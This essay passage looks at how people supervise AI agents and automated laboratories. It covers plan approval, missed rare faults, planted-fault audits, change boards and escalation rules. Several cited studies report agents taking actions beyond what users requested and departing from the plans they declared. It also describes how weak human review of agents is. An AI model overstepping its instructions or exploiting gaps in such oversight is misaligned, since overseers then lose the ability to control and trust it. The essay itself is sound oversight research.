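People may well review a plan better than a single command, because a plan gives them more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks written plans among the most informative things an agent can ask a person to approve, and a raw single-line command as the least informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For instance, approving "python3 setup.py" means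 approving whatever code is in that file. Likewise, a chemist who approved "run protocol 7" would be approving whatever steps that protocol contained.

But a developer might reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong library or does the work in an inconvenient order, so a rejection doesn't always mean that someone caught a mistake. Plans also tend to come before larger pieces of work, which give people more to disagree with. Anthropic reports no test in which it planted a fault in a plan, so we can't tell from the 39% how many faulty plans people catch. Similarly, a chemist might reject a campaign because they would rather study another solvent. That objection is useful, but it doesn't show whether the chemist would notice a dangerous temperature.

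In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts that followed from them. Three of the plans contained one planted error each: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps. People judged the faulty plans less accurately than the sound ones, though no plan had more than six steps. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Letting them edit the plan and supervise each step helped when the plan was imperfect, but sometimes made a plan worse. It also didn't teach them when to trust the agent, possibly because wrong plans still looked plausible.

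Neither experiment compared approving a plan with approving its steps separately. Yan's 2026 preprint, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, came closer to comparing units of approval. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action separately, another let a model review the actions, and a third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

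The group using standing rules had the weakest protection, blocking 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). The published counts imply that the standing-rules group blocked about 40%, which would put the group that approved each action at about 60%.

This is weak evidence against approving things in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and so postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, a person approved 133 at the time, and 15 ran automatically because of an "allow" rule. The experiment mostly compared two forms of case-by-case approval, and it doesn't show why people with rules approved more. It suggests that a laboratory whose campaign limits are full of "ask the chemist" clauses may do the work of writing limits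 and still have the weaknesses of reviewing single experiments.

People also enlarge the approval unit on their own. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands in advance, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Similarly, in a laboratory that requires a signature for every experiment, a chemist could select the whole queue and approve it with one click, which would amount to campaign approval without the limits.

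Approving a plan is also of little use if the agent then does something else. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that, for agents built in a common way, only 22 to 45% of runs followed the structure of the declared plan. Using separate programs to enforce the plan solved this and increased the number of tasks completed. The result supports enforcing campaign limits in software, as the Toronto laboratory did.

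### Why rare faults are easy to miss

Breast cancer screening offers better evidence about experts, because radiologists read real images in their own field. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were planted. About 1% of the mammograms they read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers.

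In the laboratory, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were not too faint to see. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, so the frequency of cancer was not the only difference between the two settings. But one would expect them to take more care in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real, and they missed more cancers there.

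Controlled experiments with ordinary volunteers give much the same result. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original demonstration by Wolfe and colleagues, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Signal detection theory helps to explain it by separating a reviewer's ability from their willingness to object. Let $H$ be the share of faulty proposals the reviewer refuses and $F$ the share of sound ones. Then

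$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the reviewer tells faulty proposals from sound ones. The criterion, $c$, measures how much evidence they want before they object.

Suppose a reviewer with a $d'$ of 2 reads 400 proposals, two of them faulty. With a criterion of 0, the reviewer catches 84% of faults, or 1.7 on average, but also refuses 63 sound proposals. With a criterion of 1, the reviewer refuses only nine sound proposals but catches just half the faults. The reviewer is equally able to tell faulty proposals from sound ones in both cases. The higher criterion avoids about 80 unnecessary refusals for every extra fault it lets through, which is a sensible trade if a fault ruins one vial but a terrible one if it could injure somebody.

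Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, the criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while sensitivity did not change significantly. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. The average shift is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias. In most comparisons, targets appeared in 2 to 5% of images, so the results provide little evidence about faults as rare as 1 in 200.

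The shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A chemist who approves 50 recipes and sees all 50 finish without incident gets similar feedback.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). In the interview study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners similarly admitted to clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

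Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of using one's own judgement, adds to the problem. Radiologists look for cancer in images that come with no recommendation, whereas a proposed recipe comes with the software's implicit recommendation and often a fluent justification. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to help people judge an AI system that they know is right most of the time. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research in which people followed wrong advice even when they would have decided better alone.

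Rarity may also help explain why Yan's participants blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions when they had to approve each action individually, while Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were faulty, which regularly reminded people that the agent could go wrong, whereas Anthropic's testers faced only one planted command. The two tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to rarity.

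### Two faults in 400 proposals

Suppose a laboratory reviews 400 proposals one at a time and 1 in 200 is faulty. The set contains two faults on average. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of them will find

$$400\times\frac{1}{200}\times 0.136\approx 0.27$$

faults, and the other 1.73 will go ahead. There is about a 24% chance of catching any at all. At five minutes each, the reviews take 33 hours, so the laboratory spends roughly 120 hours of a chemist's time for every fault caught.

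The detection rate matters a great deal here, but the approval rate barely changes with it. The last column of the table assumes that the reviewer never refuses a sound proposal.

| Share of faults caught | Where the rate comes from | Faults caught, of two | Proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Coding testers after 50 or more prompts | 0.10 | 99.98% |
| 13.6% | All coding testers | 0.27 | 99.93% |
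| 70% | Radiologists in routine work | 1.40 | 99.65% |
| 100% | A perfect reviewer | 2.00 | 99.50% |

A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of the proposals, and someone who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%. About 13% of such sets contain no faults, and for those the two approval rates are the same. A high approval rate therefore does not prove rubber-stamping, which means approving without looking closely enough to detect a fault, because the software may simply make good proposals. Similarly, the 97% approval rate for single coding prompts is compatible with excellent review if fewer than 3% of them are dangerous, although the results for the planted commands suggest that the review was not excellent.

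Hospitals face a similar problem in judging whether doctors are right to override warnings from prescribing software. A doctor who dismisses a warning about two drugs that a patient has taken together safely for years is not being careless. Telling good overrides from bad ones requires checking whether each warning was right for that patient.

The approval rate also leaves out supervision that happens after approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users switch on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. Approval rates alone would therefore understate how carefully experienced users supervise the agent.

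Outcomes are more informative than approval rates. Anthropic had a model grade the damage in sessions that its safety software had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under the classifier. Developers chose how to work, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the gap does not show that manual approval caused the extra harm.

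### Planting faults on purpose

An auditor can measure a reviewer's detection rate by planting faults and counting how many the reviewer catches. Evans and colleagues suggest this as a routine audit for screening clinics. Many countries already require it in airports, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards.

Planting also makes people somewhat better at finding targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter among similar ones. They scattered extra trials through the task in which a letter was always present, and told the students the answer afterwards. In one experiment with 32 students, detection on the real trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. But in another experiment, students got no better at finding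 a letter that the researchers never planted. So planting recipes with overheated solvents would probably not help a chemist notice a missing stirring command.

The gain also requires a lot of extra review. The experiment with 32 students used one planted trial for every three real ones. At that ratio, a laboratory with 400 proposals would need about 133 planted ones and 11 more hours of review. With an improvement of 7.6 percentage points, reviewers would then catch, on average, 0.15 more of the two real faults.

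Other results are mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only one worked. That remedy, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

Planted faults are more useful for measurement, because a few are enough to expose a serious problem. If a reviewer catches three out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 3% to 38%, which rules out their catching most faults. The audit will probably overstate the reviewer's detection rate, though, because people find common faults more easily, and adding 20 planted faults to 400 proposals raises the fault rate from 0.5% to about 5%.

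A proposal with a planted fault also has a definite right answer, which ordinary research proposals often lack. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three PhD-level social scientists assessed 280 AI-assisted research projects with the same scoring guide. Their agreement was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) works through an organic-chemistry case and recommends establishing the correct answer independently before introducing one known error. It also recommends comparing a neutral request with an explicit instruction to look for errors. A laboratory would also need to make sure that the robot cannot run a planted recipe even if the chemist approves it.

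### Reasons, rotation and smaller loads

Ghosh and colleagues tested two ways of getting reviewers to think by asking them for reasons. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan before giving a final judgement, and another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

The people who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than those who considered a failed step, but neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". In a statistical model that accounted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with lower odds of a correct judgement than just clicking (odds ratio 0.45). Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions question, but their results do not show that it works better than no question. The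 participants were online volunteers reviewing writing plans, so a well-chosen question for chemists, such as "What is the boiling point of this solvent?", might still work, as it would at least force them to look up the relevant fact.

Changing reviewers may plausibly help, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Suppose one person catches 17% of faults in the first 50 proposals and 5% after that. Reading all 400 in a single session, this person would catch, on average, 0.13 of the two expected faults. Eight such people reading 50 each would catch 0.34, more than twice as many, but would still miss 1.66. One person could do as well over eight fresh sessions if tiredness causes the decline.

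Having two people read every proposal would raise detection from 13.6% to about 25% if their mistakes were independent, which they probably would not be. Becker and colleagues report conflicting results on whether double reading reduces the low-prevalence effect. They also note that making people wait before they respond does not eliminate the effect, so forcing reviewers to pause before they can click Approve is unlikely to help much.

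Reducing the number of requests should help if tiredness is the problem, but the remaining requests also have to be easier to judge. Yan's standing rules reduced prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but protection got worse, and the rules did not reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people missed small but important errors in a long list of an agent's steps. Their redesigned display reduced the time people needed to find errors. A reviewer of 16 similar recipes might likewise do better with a table of their differences than with 16 complete procedures.

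These remedies need testing on scientists. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) observes that most research aims to improve autonomous research agents, not to help scientists inspect what the agents produce. A useful experiment would give chemists the same 60 recipes as separate proposals, as batches of six, or as campaign limits, with the same planted faults in each version. It would count the faults they catch and the sound proposals they refuse.

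The classifier's 89% doesn't show that software could do this reviewing instead, because whether a command deletes a database is a much narrower question than whether an experiment can support its conclusion. In *Tampered ML* (2026), language models compared pairs of machine-learning experiments that were identical except for one planted flaw. Leading models often failed to pick the sound design, and their answers changed with the order of the two designs. They also favoured specific, transparent and conventional procedures, even when those procedures contained the flaw. A chemist or a program reviewing a single proposal wouldn't have a sound version to compare it with.

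## Studies of software delivery: change approval boards

Experiments with planted faults show whether a reviewer notices a mistake, but not whether approval reduces failures in ordinary work. Software organisations provide some evidence on this because many release thousands of changes a year and log the failures, and they differ in who has to approve a change.

### How a change approval board works

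Suppose a developer wants to change a bank's payment service. In an organisation with a change approval board (also called a change advisory board), the developer opens a ticket that describes the change, its risks and how to undo it. The board, a group from outside the development team, approves, refuses or postpones the ticket. It also schedules changes so that two teams don't alter connected systems on the same night. If the board approves the change, the team releases it to production (the live system) and logs an incident if the service fails or gets worse.

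The main alternative is peer review, in which another developer on the same team reads the change before it is merged into the main code. With either method, the team can often roll back a bad release by restoring the previous version. It can also start with a canary release, giving the new version to perhaps 10% of users and expanding access only if nothing goes wrong.

### A million changes at British financial firms

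The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, analysed more than one million production changes made in 2019. Its main sample was 23 banks, insurers and other firms. Their change approval boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. The FCA therefore questioned how well boards work as a check, and suggested that many act more like "flight control", coordinating changes rather than inspecting them.

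| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |

Major changes caused 2,600 incidents. The FCA gives the total number of incidents caused by changes of all kinds as 13,767 in one place and nearly 20,000 in another. On either figure, more than four-fifths came from changes that were not major. A board that reviewed only major changes could not have prevented those incidents.

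The table does not show that boards are useless or that they cause failures, because the FCA did not compare similar changes with and without a board. Firms send major changes to a board because they expect trouble, and people from the firms told the FCA that these changes were complex and hard to break into smaller parts. Without a board, 7.6% of them might have failed, in which case the boards halved the risk, or only 3.8%, in which case the boards made no difference.

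The approval rate also does not show how many incidents a board prevents. Suppose teams propose 100 major changes, the board refuses ten, and about three of the other 90 (3.8%) cause incidents. If all ten refused changes would have caused incidents, the board cut the number of incidents from about 13 to three. If they were no riskier than the rest, it prevented about 0.4 incidents on average. Even a board that refuses nothing may prevent some incidents, because developers who expect questions may test their work more carefully.

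Firms rush emergency changes through with fewer checks, yet they recorded slightly fewer incidents from these changes than average. That count may be too low. The FCA points out that an incident is often already open for the problem that the emergency change is meant to fix, so if the fix fails, the firm may not log a new one.

Firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates, a measure that combined the number of incidents per change with their severity, their duration and whether customers noticed. But these firms also differed in other ways. Of those that released at least weekly, 78% had mostly or fully automated the process and 89% built their systems from small services that a team can release separately (the percentages would fit seven and eight firms out of nine). They also tended to have less old technology, and the FCA linked old technology to more failures. There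 were too few firms to show how much of the difference in success rates came from releasing often.

Two other findings complicate the case against formal control. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. Firms that did more of their work by DevOps methods, which bring developers and operations staff together and usually involve frequent automated releases, had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA considered its sample too small to draw a firm conclusion about DevOps.

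### What DORA asked, and how finely it measured

For *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group at Google Cloud, surveyed almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers, and asked them directly about approval. They also reported how often their organisation released software, how long finished code took to go live, how long it took to restore service after a failure, and what percentage of changes caused a failure that needed a fix or rollback. DORA then sorted the respondents into four groups by performance.

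Respondents whose organisation required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group, which was only 12% of the sample. If half the respondents had such a process, about 17% of that half would be low performers, compared with 7% of the rest, so most organisations with formal approval would still not be low performers. The grouping also depends heavily on speed, so an approval process that delayed releases could put an organisation in a lower group even if it caused no failures.

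DORA therefore looked at failures separately, and found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer of them. This is the most important result for a laboratory, but the measurement was coarse. Respondents reported their failure rate by choosing one of six bands, the lowest being 0 to 15%. Both of the FCA's averages, 1.6% and 3.8%, fall inside that band. If a board had cut an organisation's failure rate from 4% to 2%, its survey answer would have been the same. DORA's result is therefore good evidence against a large benefit at organisations with very high failure rates, but it provides little evidence about small reductions in rare failures.

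The answers were also estimates rather than records, and someone who resents the approval process may describe everything else too negatively. DORA recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so it reached mainly organisations that already knew about DevOps. Because it surveyed each person only once, it could not tell whether approval or poor performance came first. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Boards would then be more common where failures were common, even if each board helped somewhat.

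Earlier surveys gave similar results. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014) had more than 9,200 responses. One of its co-authors wrote in *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (Continuous Delivery, 2014) that external approval slowed delivery while doing "almost nothing to improve stability". *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) found no correlation between external approval and the change failure rate, and concluded that such approval is worse than no approval process at all. Survey correlations are not enough to support that conclusion. The repeated result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the surveys share much of their method and some of their authors, so they could all have the same bias.

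Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, a separate survey, also associated effective change management with more automation and less manual approval. DORA's current guidance on change approval relies on the 2019 findings. The clearest disagreement comes from the FCA's results on governance and on DevOps, but neither result isolates the effect of a board.

### Slow approval and large releases

DORA also proposed that approval could make releases more dangerous. Each extra approval slows the process, so teams release less often and put more changes into each release. A larger release affects more of the live system, which makes a failure more likely and more serious. DORA reports that its data supported this hypothesis but does not give figures for the separate steps. If approval also catches some faults, the two effects could cancel out, which would explain why formal approval was not linked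 to fewer failures.

Some of the extra risk may be a matter of counting. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of breaking the service, and a team makes 20 changes a month. If it releases them separately, 1% of its releases fail. If it waits for a monthly board and releases all 20 together, the chance that the release contains at least one fault is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%$$

The expected number of faults is 0.2 a month in both cases, although the failure rate per release is 18 times higher for the large release. Large releases still have drawbacks. Twenty changes form 190 pairs, any of which might conflict. After a failure, the team has to work out which change caused it, and a rollback removes the 19 good changes along with the bad one.

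The first part of this argument applies directly to a laboratory. At 24 experiments a day, a committee that met once a week would have to approve 168 recipes at a time to keep the chemist's robot busy. The whole campaign has a budget of only 60, so a committee this slow would end up approving all of it at once instead of giving separate approvals.

The second part applies much less well to laboratory experiments. Twenty code changes become parts of one working system, while 20 recipes usually go into 20 separate vials. A bad recipe then spoils only its own vial, and the chemist can see which one failed. A large batch is riskier only when the experiments share something that can fail, such as a plate or a stock solution, or when a hazardous reaction could damage nearby vials.

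### Twice the output, with less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Under their more cautious model, the researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to the AI tools.

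The number of changes at the company grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Merged into the main code | 91% | 85% |

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all changes. In the weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. So the company reduced human review considerably without a sudden rise in the most visible kind of failure.

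This is weaker evidence against human review than it first appears. AI review expanded at the same time, so the study shows what happened when software took over part of the reviewing, not what happens when nobody reviews. The company did not randomly choose which changes a person would read, and people may have kept reading the riskier ones. He and colleagues warn that reverts do not capture incidents, undiscovered defects or how hard the code will be to maintain, and they did not measure these separately.

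The number of changes also grew, which the percentages don't show. Of every 100 changes in early 2025, about 11 had no human reviewer. By April 2026 there were 310 changes for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of the 310 had no human reviewer, nine times as many as before. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times even though the share of changes reverted did not rise. Likewise, a laboratory that triples its experiments at a constant accident rate will have three times as many accidents.

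Other studies have found conflicting results on speed. He et al. found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes merged faster than people's on average, possibly because they were smaller and more focused. A quick approval may also mean that nobody reviewed the change. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, contributors did not explicitly review most changes made by a person working with AI before closing them.

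It is also unclear whether human review falls everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. The typical gap in human review between AI-written and other changes was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

Evidence on failures is also mixed. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on a survey in June and July 2025, linked AI use with less stable releases. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to a larger volume of changes combined with weak testing and slow feedback. CircleCI (2026), which sells software for testing and releasing code, analysed nearly 28 million automated workflows and found that average activity had grown 59% in a year. Thoughtworks (2026), which sponsored that analysis, reports that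 the success rate on the main code fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. However, a failed automated test may have caught a fault before any user saw it, so this figure is not comparable with the FCA's incidents or He and colleagues' reverts.

### What carries over to a laboratory

Software teams can tolerate light approval partly because they can recover quickly. DORA's best performers usually restored service in less than an hour. DORA also assumes, in its definition of a failure, that the damage can be repaired with a fix or a rollback.

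| | Software change | Laboratory experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Testing first | Automated tests on a copy, often cheap to repeat | A simulation may be wrong, and a trial run uses material |
| Starting small | Release to a few users | Run at small scale, although some hazards appear only at larger scale |
| Undoing a mistake | Restore the previous version | Correct the data or settings; used samples and released hazards are gone |
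| Noticing a mistake | Monitoring can detect an outage within minutes | A wrong result may look normal without controls |

Software and laboratory work differ only in degree in how reversible their mistakes are. For example, a software team cannot roll back a leak of private data, while a chemist who ruins a cheap vial can prepare another. The approver should therefore ask how hard each mistake would be to correct.

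Evidence that approval is not worth the delay in software applies to laboratory work when a fault can be fixed quickly, but hardly at all when it destroys something that takes weeks to replace. Suppose a chemist spends five minutes reviewing each of 100 proposals, two of which are faulty, and catches one. The review takes a little over eight hours. If the fault would have led to an hour of repeated work, the review takes about seven hours more than it saves. If it would have destroyed a sample that took three weeks to make, the review saves more than 100 working hours.

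Peer review may transfer to laboratories better than frequent release does, because the main argument for it does not depend on rollback. DORA warns that people far from a change may not understand what it will do. A distant committee could miss an incompatible pair like Argonne's solvent and plate, while a colleague who uses both every week might notice. The colleague can also answer within the hour. But a close colleague may overlook the same things as the chemist, and some hazards need a specialist. DORA still sees boards as useful for coordinating teams and making important trade-offs. A laboratory's safety committee could similarly set the campaign limits and leave individual recipes to people in the laboratory.

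DORA's survey compared kinds of approver and process. It did not test how many changes one approval should cover, so it is not evidence for approving whole campaigns. DORA recommends that a teammate review every change, with automatic limits on matters such as computing costs. In a laboratory, this would mean approving each experiment within campaign limits. Robots can produce proposals too quickly for people to review each one, as AI did at the company He and colleagues studied. The reviewers there were fellow developers, but about half of all changes still got a human approval without a single comment.

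## Sending only costly, unusual or flagged experiments to a person

A laboratory with more proposals than people can read could let routine experiments run under campaign limits and send only the exceptions to a person. This approach, called escalation, combines approval of whole campaigns with approval of single experiments. If a chemist approves limits for 60 experiments and the software flags three recipes, the chemist signs four times, once for the campaign and once for each exception. Nobody reads the other 57 recipes before they run, so the approach depends heavily on how well the software chooses which recipes to flag.

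### When a review is worth its cost

Asking a person makes sense when the expected loss that the review would prevent exceeds the cost of the review and the delay:

$$p\,d\,L > C_{\text{review}}+C_{\text{delay}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the proposal is faulty, $d$ the chance that the reviewer would catch the fault, and $L$ the loss if the faulty experiment ran. The table applies the rule to two invented cases, with the chemist's time at $60 an hour and idle robot time at $20 an hour.

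| | Cheap repeat | Expensive, hazardous reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault | 0.5% | 2% |
| Chance that the reviewer catches it | 50% | 50% |
| Loss if it runs | $20 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss prevented | $0.05 | $200 |
| Cost of review | $5 (5 minutes) | $30 (30 minutes) |
| Cost of delay | $10 (30 minutes) | $40 (2 hours) |
| Decision | Run it | Ask |

Even if the cheap repeat were certain to be faulty, this reviewer would save only $10 on average, less than the $15 it costs to ask. The hazardous reaction would be worth reviewing at any fault rate above 0.7%. Sending only exceptions to a reviewer also holds up less work than approving every experiment separately, if the robot can run routine recipes while the exceptions wait.

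Whether a review is worth its cost also depends on how often the reviewer detects faults. A reviewer with the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's coding testers would prevent only $54 of loss on average by reviewing the hazardous reaction, which is less than the $70 the review costs. But running the reaction without a review would still have an expected loss of $400, so the laboratory needs a better reviewer or a safer recipe. The rule also suits only losses that money can compensate for. If a fault could injure someone, a fixed safety limit should apply whatever the review costs.

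### What can trigger a review

Nobody knows $p$ and $L$ exactly, so the software has to rely on indirect signs. High price, scarcity and hazard suggest a large loss, while novelty, uncertainty and departures from the protocol suggest a higher chance of a fault.

An experiment's price is the easiest criterion to compute. The software multiplies the amount of each ingredient by its unit price and sums the results, so 5 mg of a catalyst at $40 per milligram adds $200. For scarce materials, it divides the amount by the remaining stock. Using 5 mg of the last 20 mg takes a quarter of the supply, even if the material was cheap. A sample that took three weeks to prepare has no catalogue price, so somebody has to enter its value by hand.

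Hazard rules compare a recipe with known limits. *Safe-SDL* writes each limit as a function $c_i(x)$ that must not exceed zero. For the earlier acetonitrile rule, this is the temperature minus 80 °C. The framework proposes escalating to a person when an operation approaches a limit or enters a new situation, so a laboratory could run acetonitrile recipes up to 70 °C, send those between 70 and 80 °C to a person, and reject anything hotter. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a design called VERID that also checks container volumes, stirring speeds and chemical compatibility in a simulation before the experiment starts.

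Some chemistry agents screen requests even earlier. *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) describes a tool in ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent, that reviews users' requests to avoid making hazardous chemicals. Flagging experiments as hazardous based on the amount of material is useful in chemistry but works poorly in biology. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* points out that small quantities limit the scale of most chemical accidents, whereas a released organism can multiply.

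To measure how unusual a recipe is, the software can calculate its distance from the most similar past experiment:

$$D(x)=\min_i\sqrt{\sum_j\left(\frac{x_j-x_{ij}}{s_j}\right)^2}$$

where $x_j$ is the proposed value of variable $j$, $x_{ij}$ its value in past experiment $i$, and $s_j$ a change that the chemist considers substantial. If that is 10 °C for temperature and 20 minutes for time, a recipe at 95 °C for 60 minutes is 2.2 units from one at 75 °C for 40 minutes. This doesn't work for solvents, so the software would have to flag every untested one.

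Bayesian optimisation already calculates a standard deviation for each recipe, so the software can flag recipes whose standard deviation is above a threshold. A lab can also train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. Predicted yields of 70, 72 and 74% for one recipe have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, while predictions of 60, 72 and 84% have one of 12. Models trained on the same data may share a mistake, though, so their agreement can be misleading. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* warns that models often extrapolate poorly to unexplored chemistry, and that an agent with badly calibrated confidence makes worse decisions.

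A program can detect departures from the protocol simply by comparing the agent's commands with the procedure a person approved and listing any that were added, removed or changed. Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who co-founded the laboratory-software project LabOS, told the biotechnology news outlet GEN that he recommends a simpler method. He adds this sentence to the agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This relies on the agent to recognise its own departures, so a separate program is safer.

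### Why uncertainty is an awkward trigger

An experiment with an uncertain outcome is often the most useful one for the search. In the earlier example, the standard deviations of candidates A, B and C were 2, 10 and 20 points. If the laboratory asks a person to approve any candidate with a standard deviation above 5 points, A runs immediately while B and C wait. But the software chooses B when κ is 1 and C when κ is 2, so the rule delays the software's first choice in both cases.

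Suppose the software proposes B just after the chemist leaves at 17:00. The robot can stay busy overnight with recipes like A, but their results will do little to improve the model. If B would have yielded 81%, the software won't have that result until the next morning. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* describes uncertainty and disagreement between models as ways to pick informative experiments, so a laboratory may use the same number to select an experiment and to delay it. Flagging experiments by their distance from past ones causes much the same problem when the aim is to explore.

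The number of requests also falls over a campaign. At the start, the model's predictions are uncertain for almost every recipe, so nearly all of them go to the chemist. This helps catch mistakes in the set-up, but it slows the campaign when new data would improve the model most. Later, the model's estimates of its own uncertainty shrink and the requests stop, whether or not those estimates are accurate.

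The decision rule avoids this problem because it combines the chance of a fault with the size of the loss. Even if an unfamiliar recipe has a 10% chance of being faulty, reviewing a $20 vial would prevent only $1 of loss on average. The software should therefore run uncertain experiments without review when they are cheap and safe, and let uncertainty trigger a review only when a fault would be expensive. It should also include the information lost by waiting in the cost of delay.

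It also helps to consider what the model is uncertain about, since an uncertain pressure might be dangerous in a way that an uncertain yield is not. If a model predicts the safety margin of a sealed vial with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of exceeding the limit is $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$. For two recipes with the same predicted margin of 2.4 bar, that chance is about 0.003% if the standard deviation is 0.6 bar, but 11.5% if it is 2 bar. The second recipe deserves a review even if the model is certain about its yield. As with SafeOpt, the calculation depends on the accuracy of the pressure model, but here a person can question the prediction.

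### What laboratories have designed and tested

Most laboratory designs for screening experiments have no published error rates. *Safe-SDL* gives an example in which an AI planner issues a command to add all of a catalyst at once. A simulation predicts that the temperature would spike to 300 °C, so the safety software rejects the command, and the planner proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes instead. No person needs to be consulted if the simulation has good data on the reaction. It may lack such data for a new reaction, which is when a chemist's judgement would be most useful. *Safe-SDL* calls the catalyst example a documented intervention and defines a false-positive rate for such systems, but reports no measured rates of false alarms or misses.

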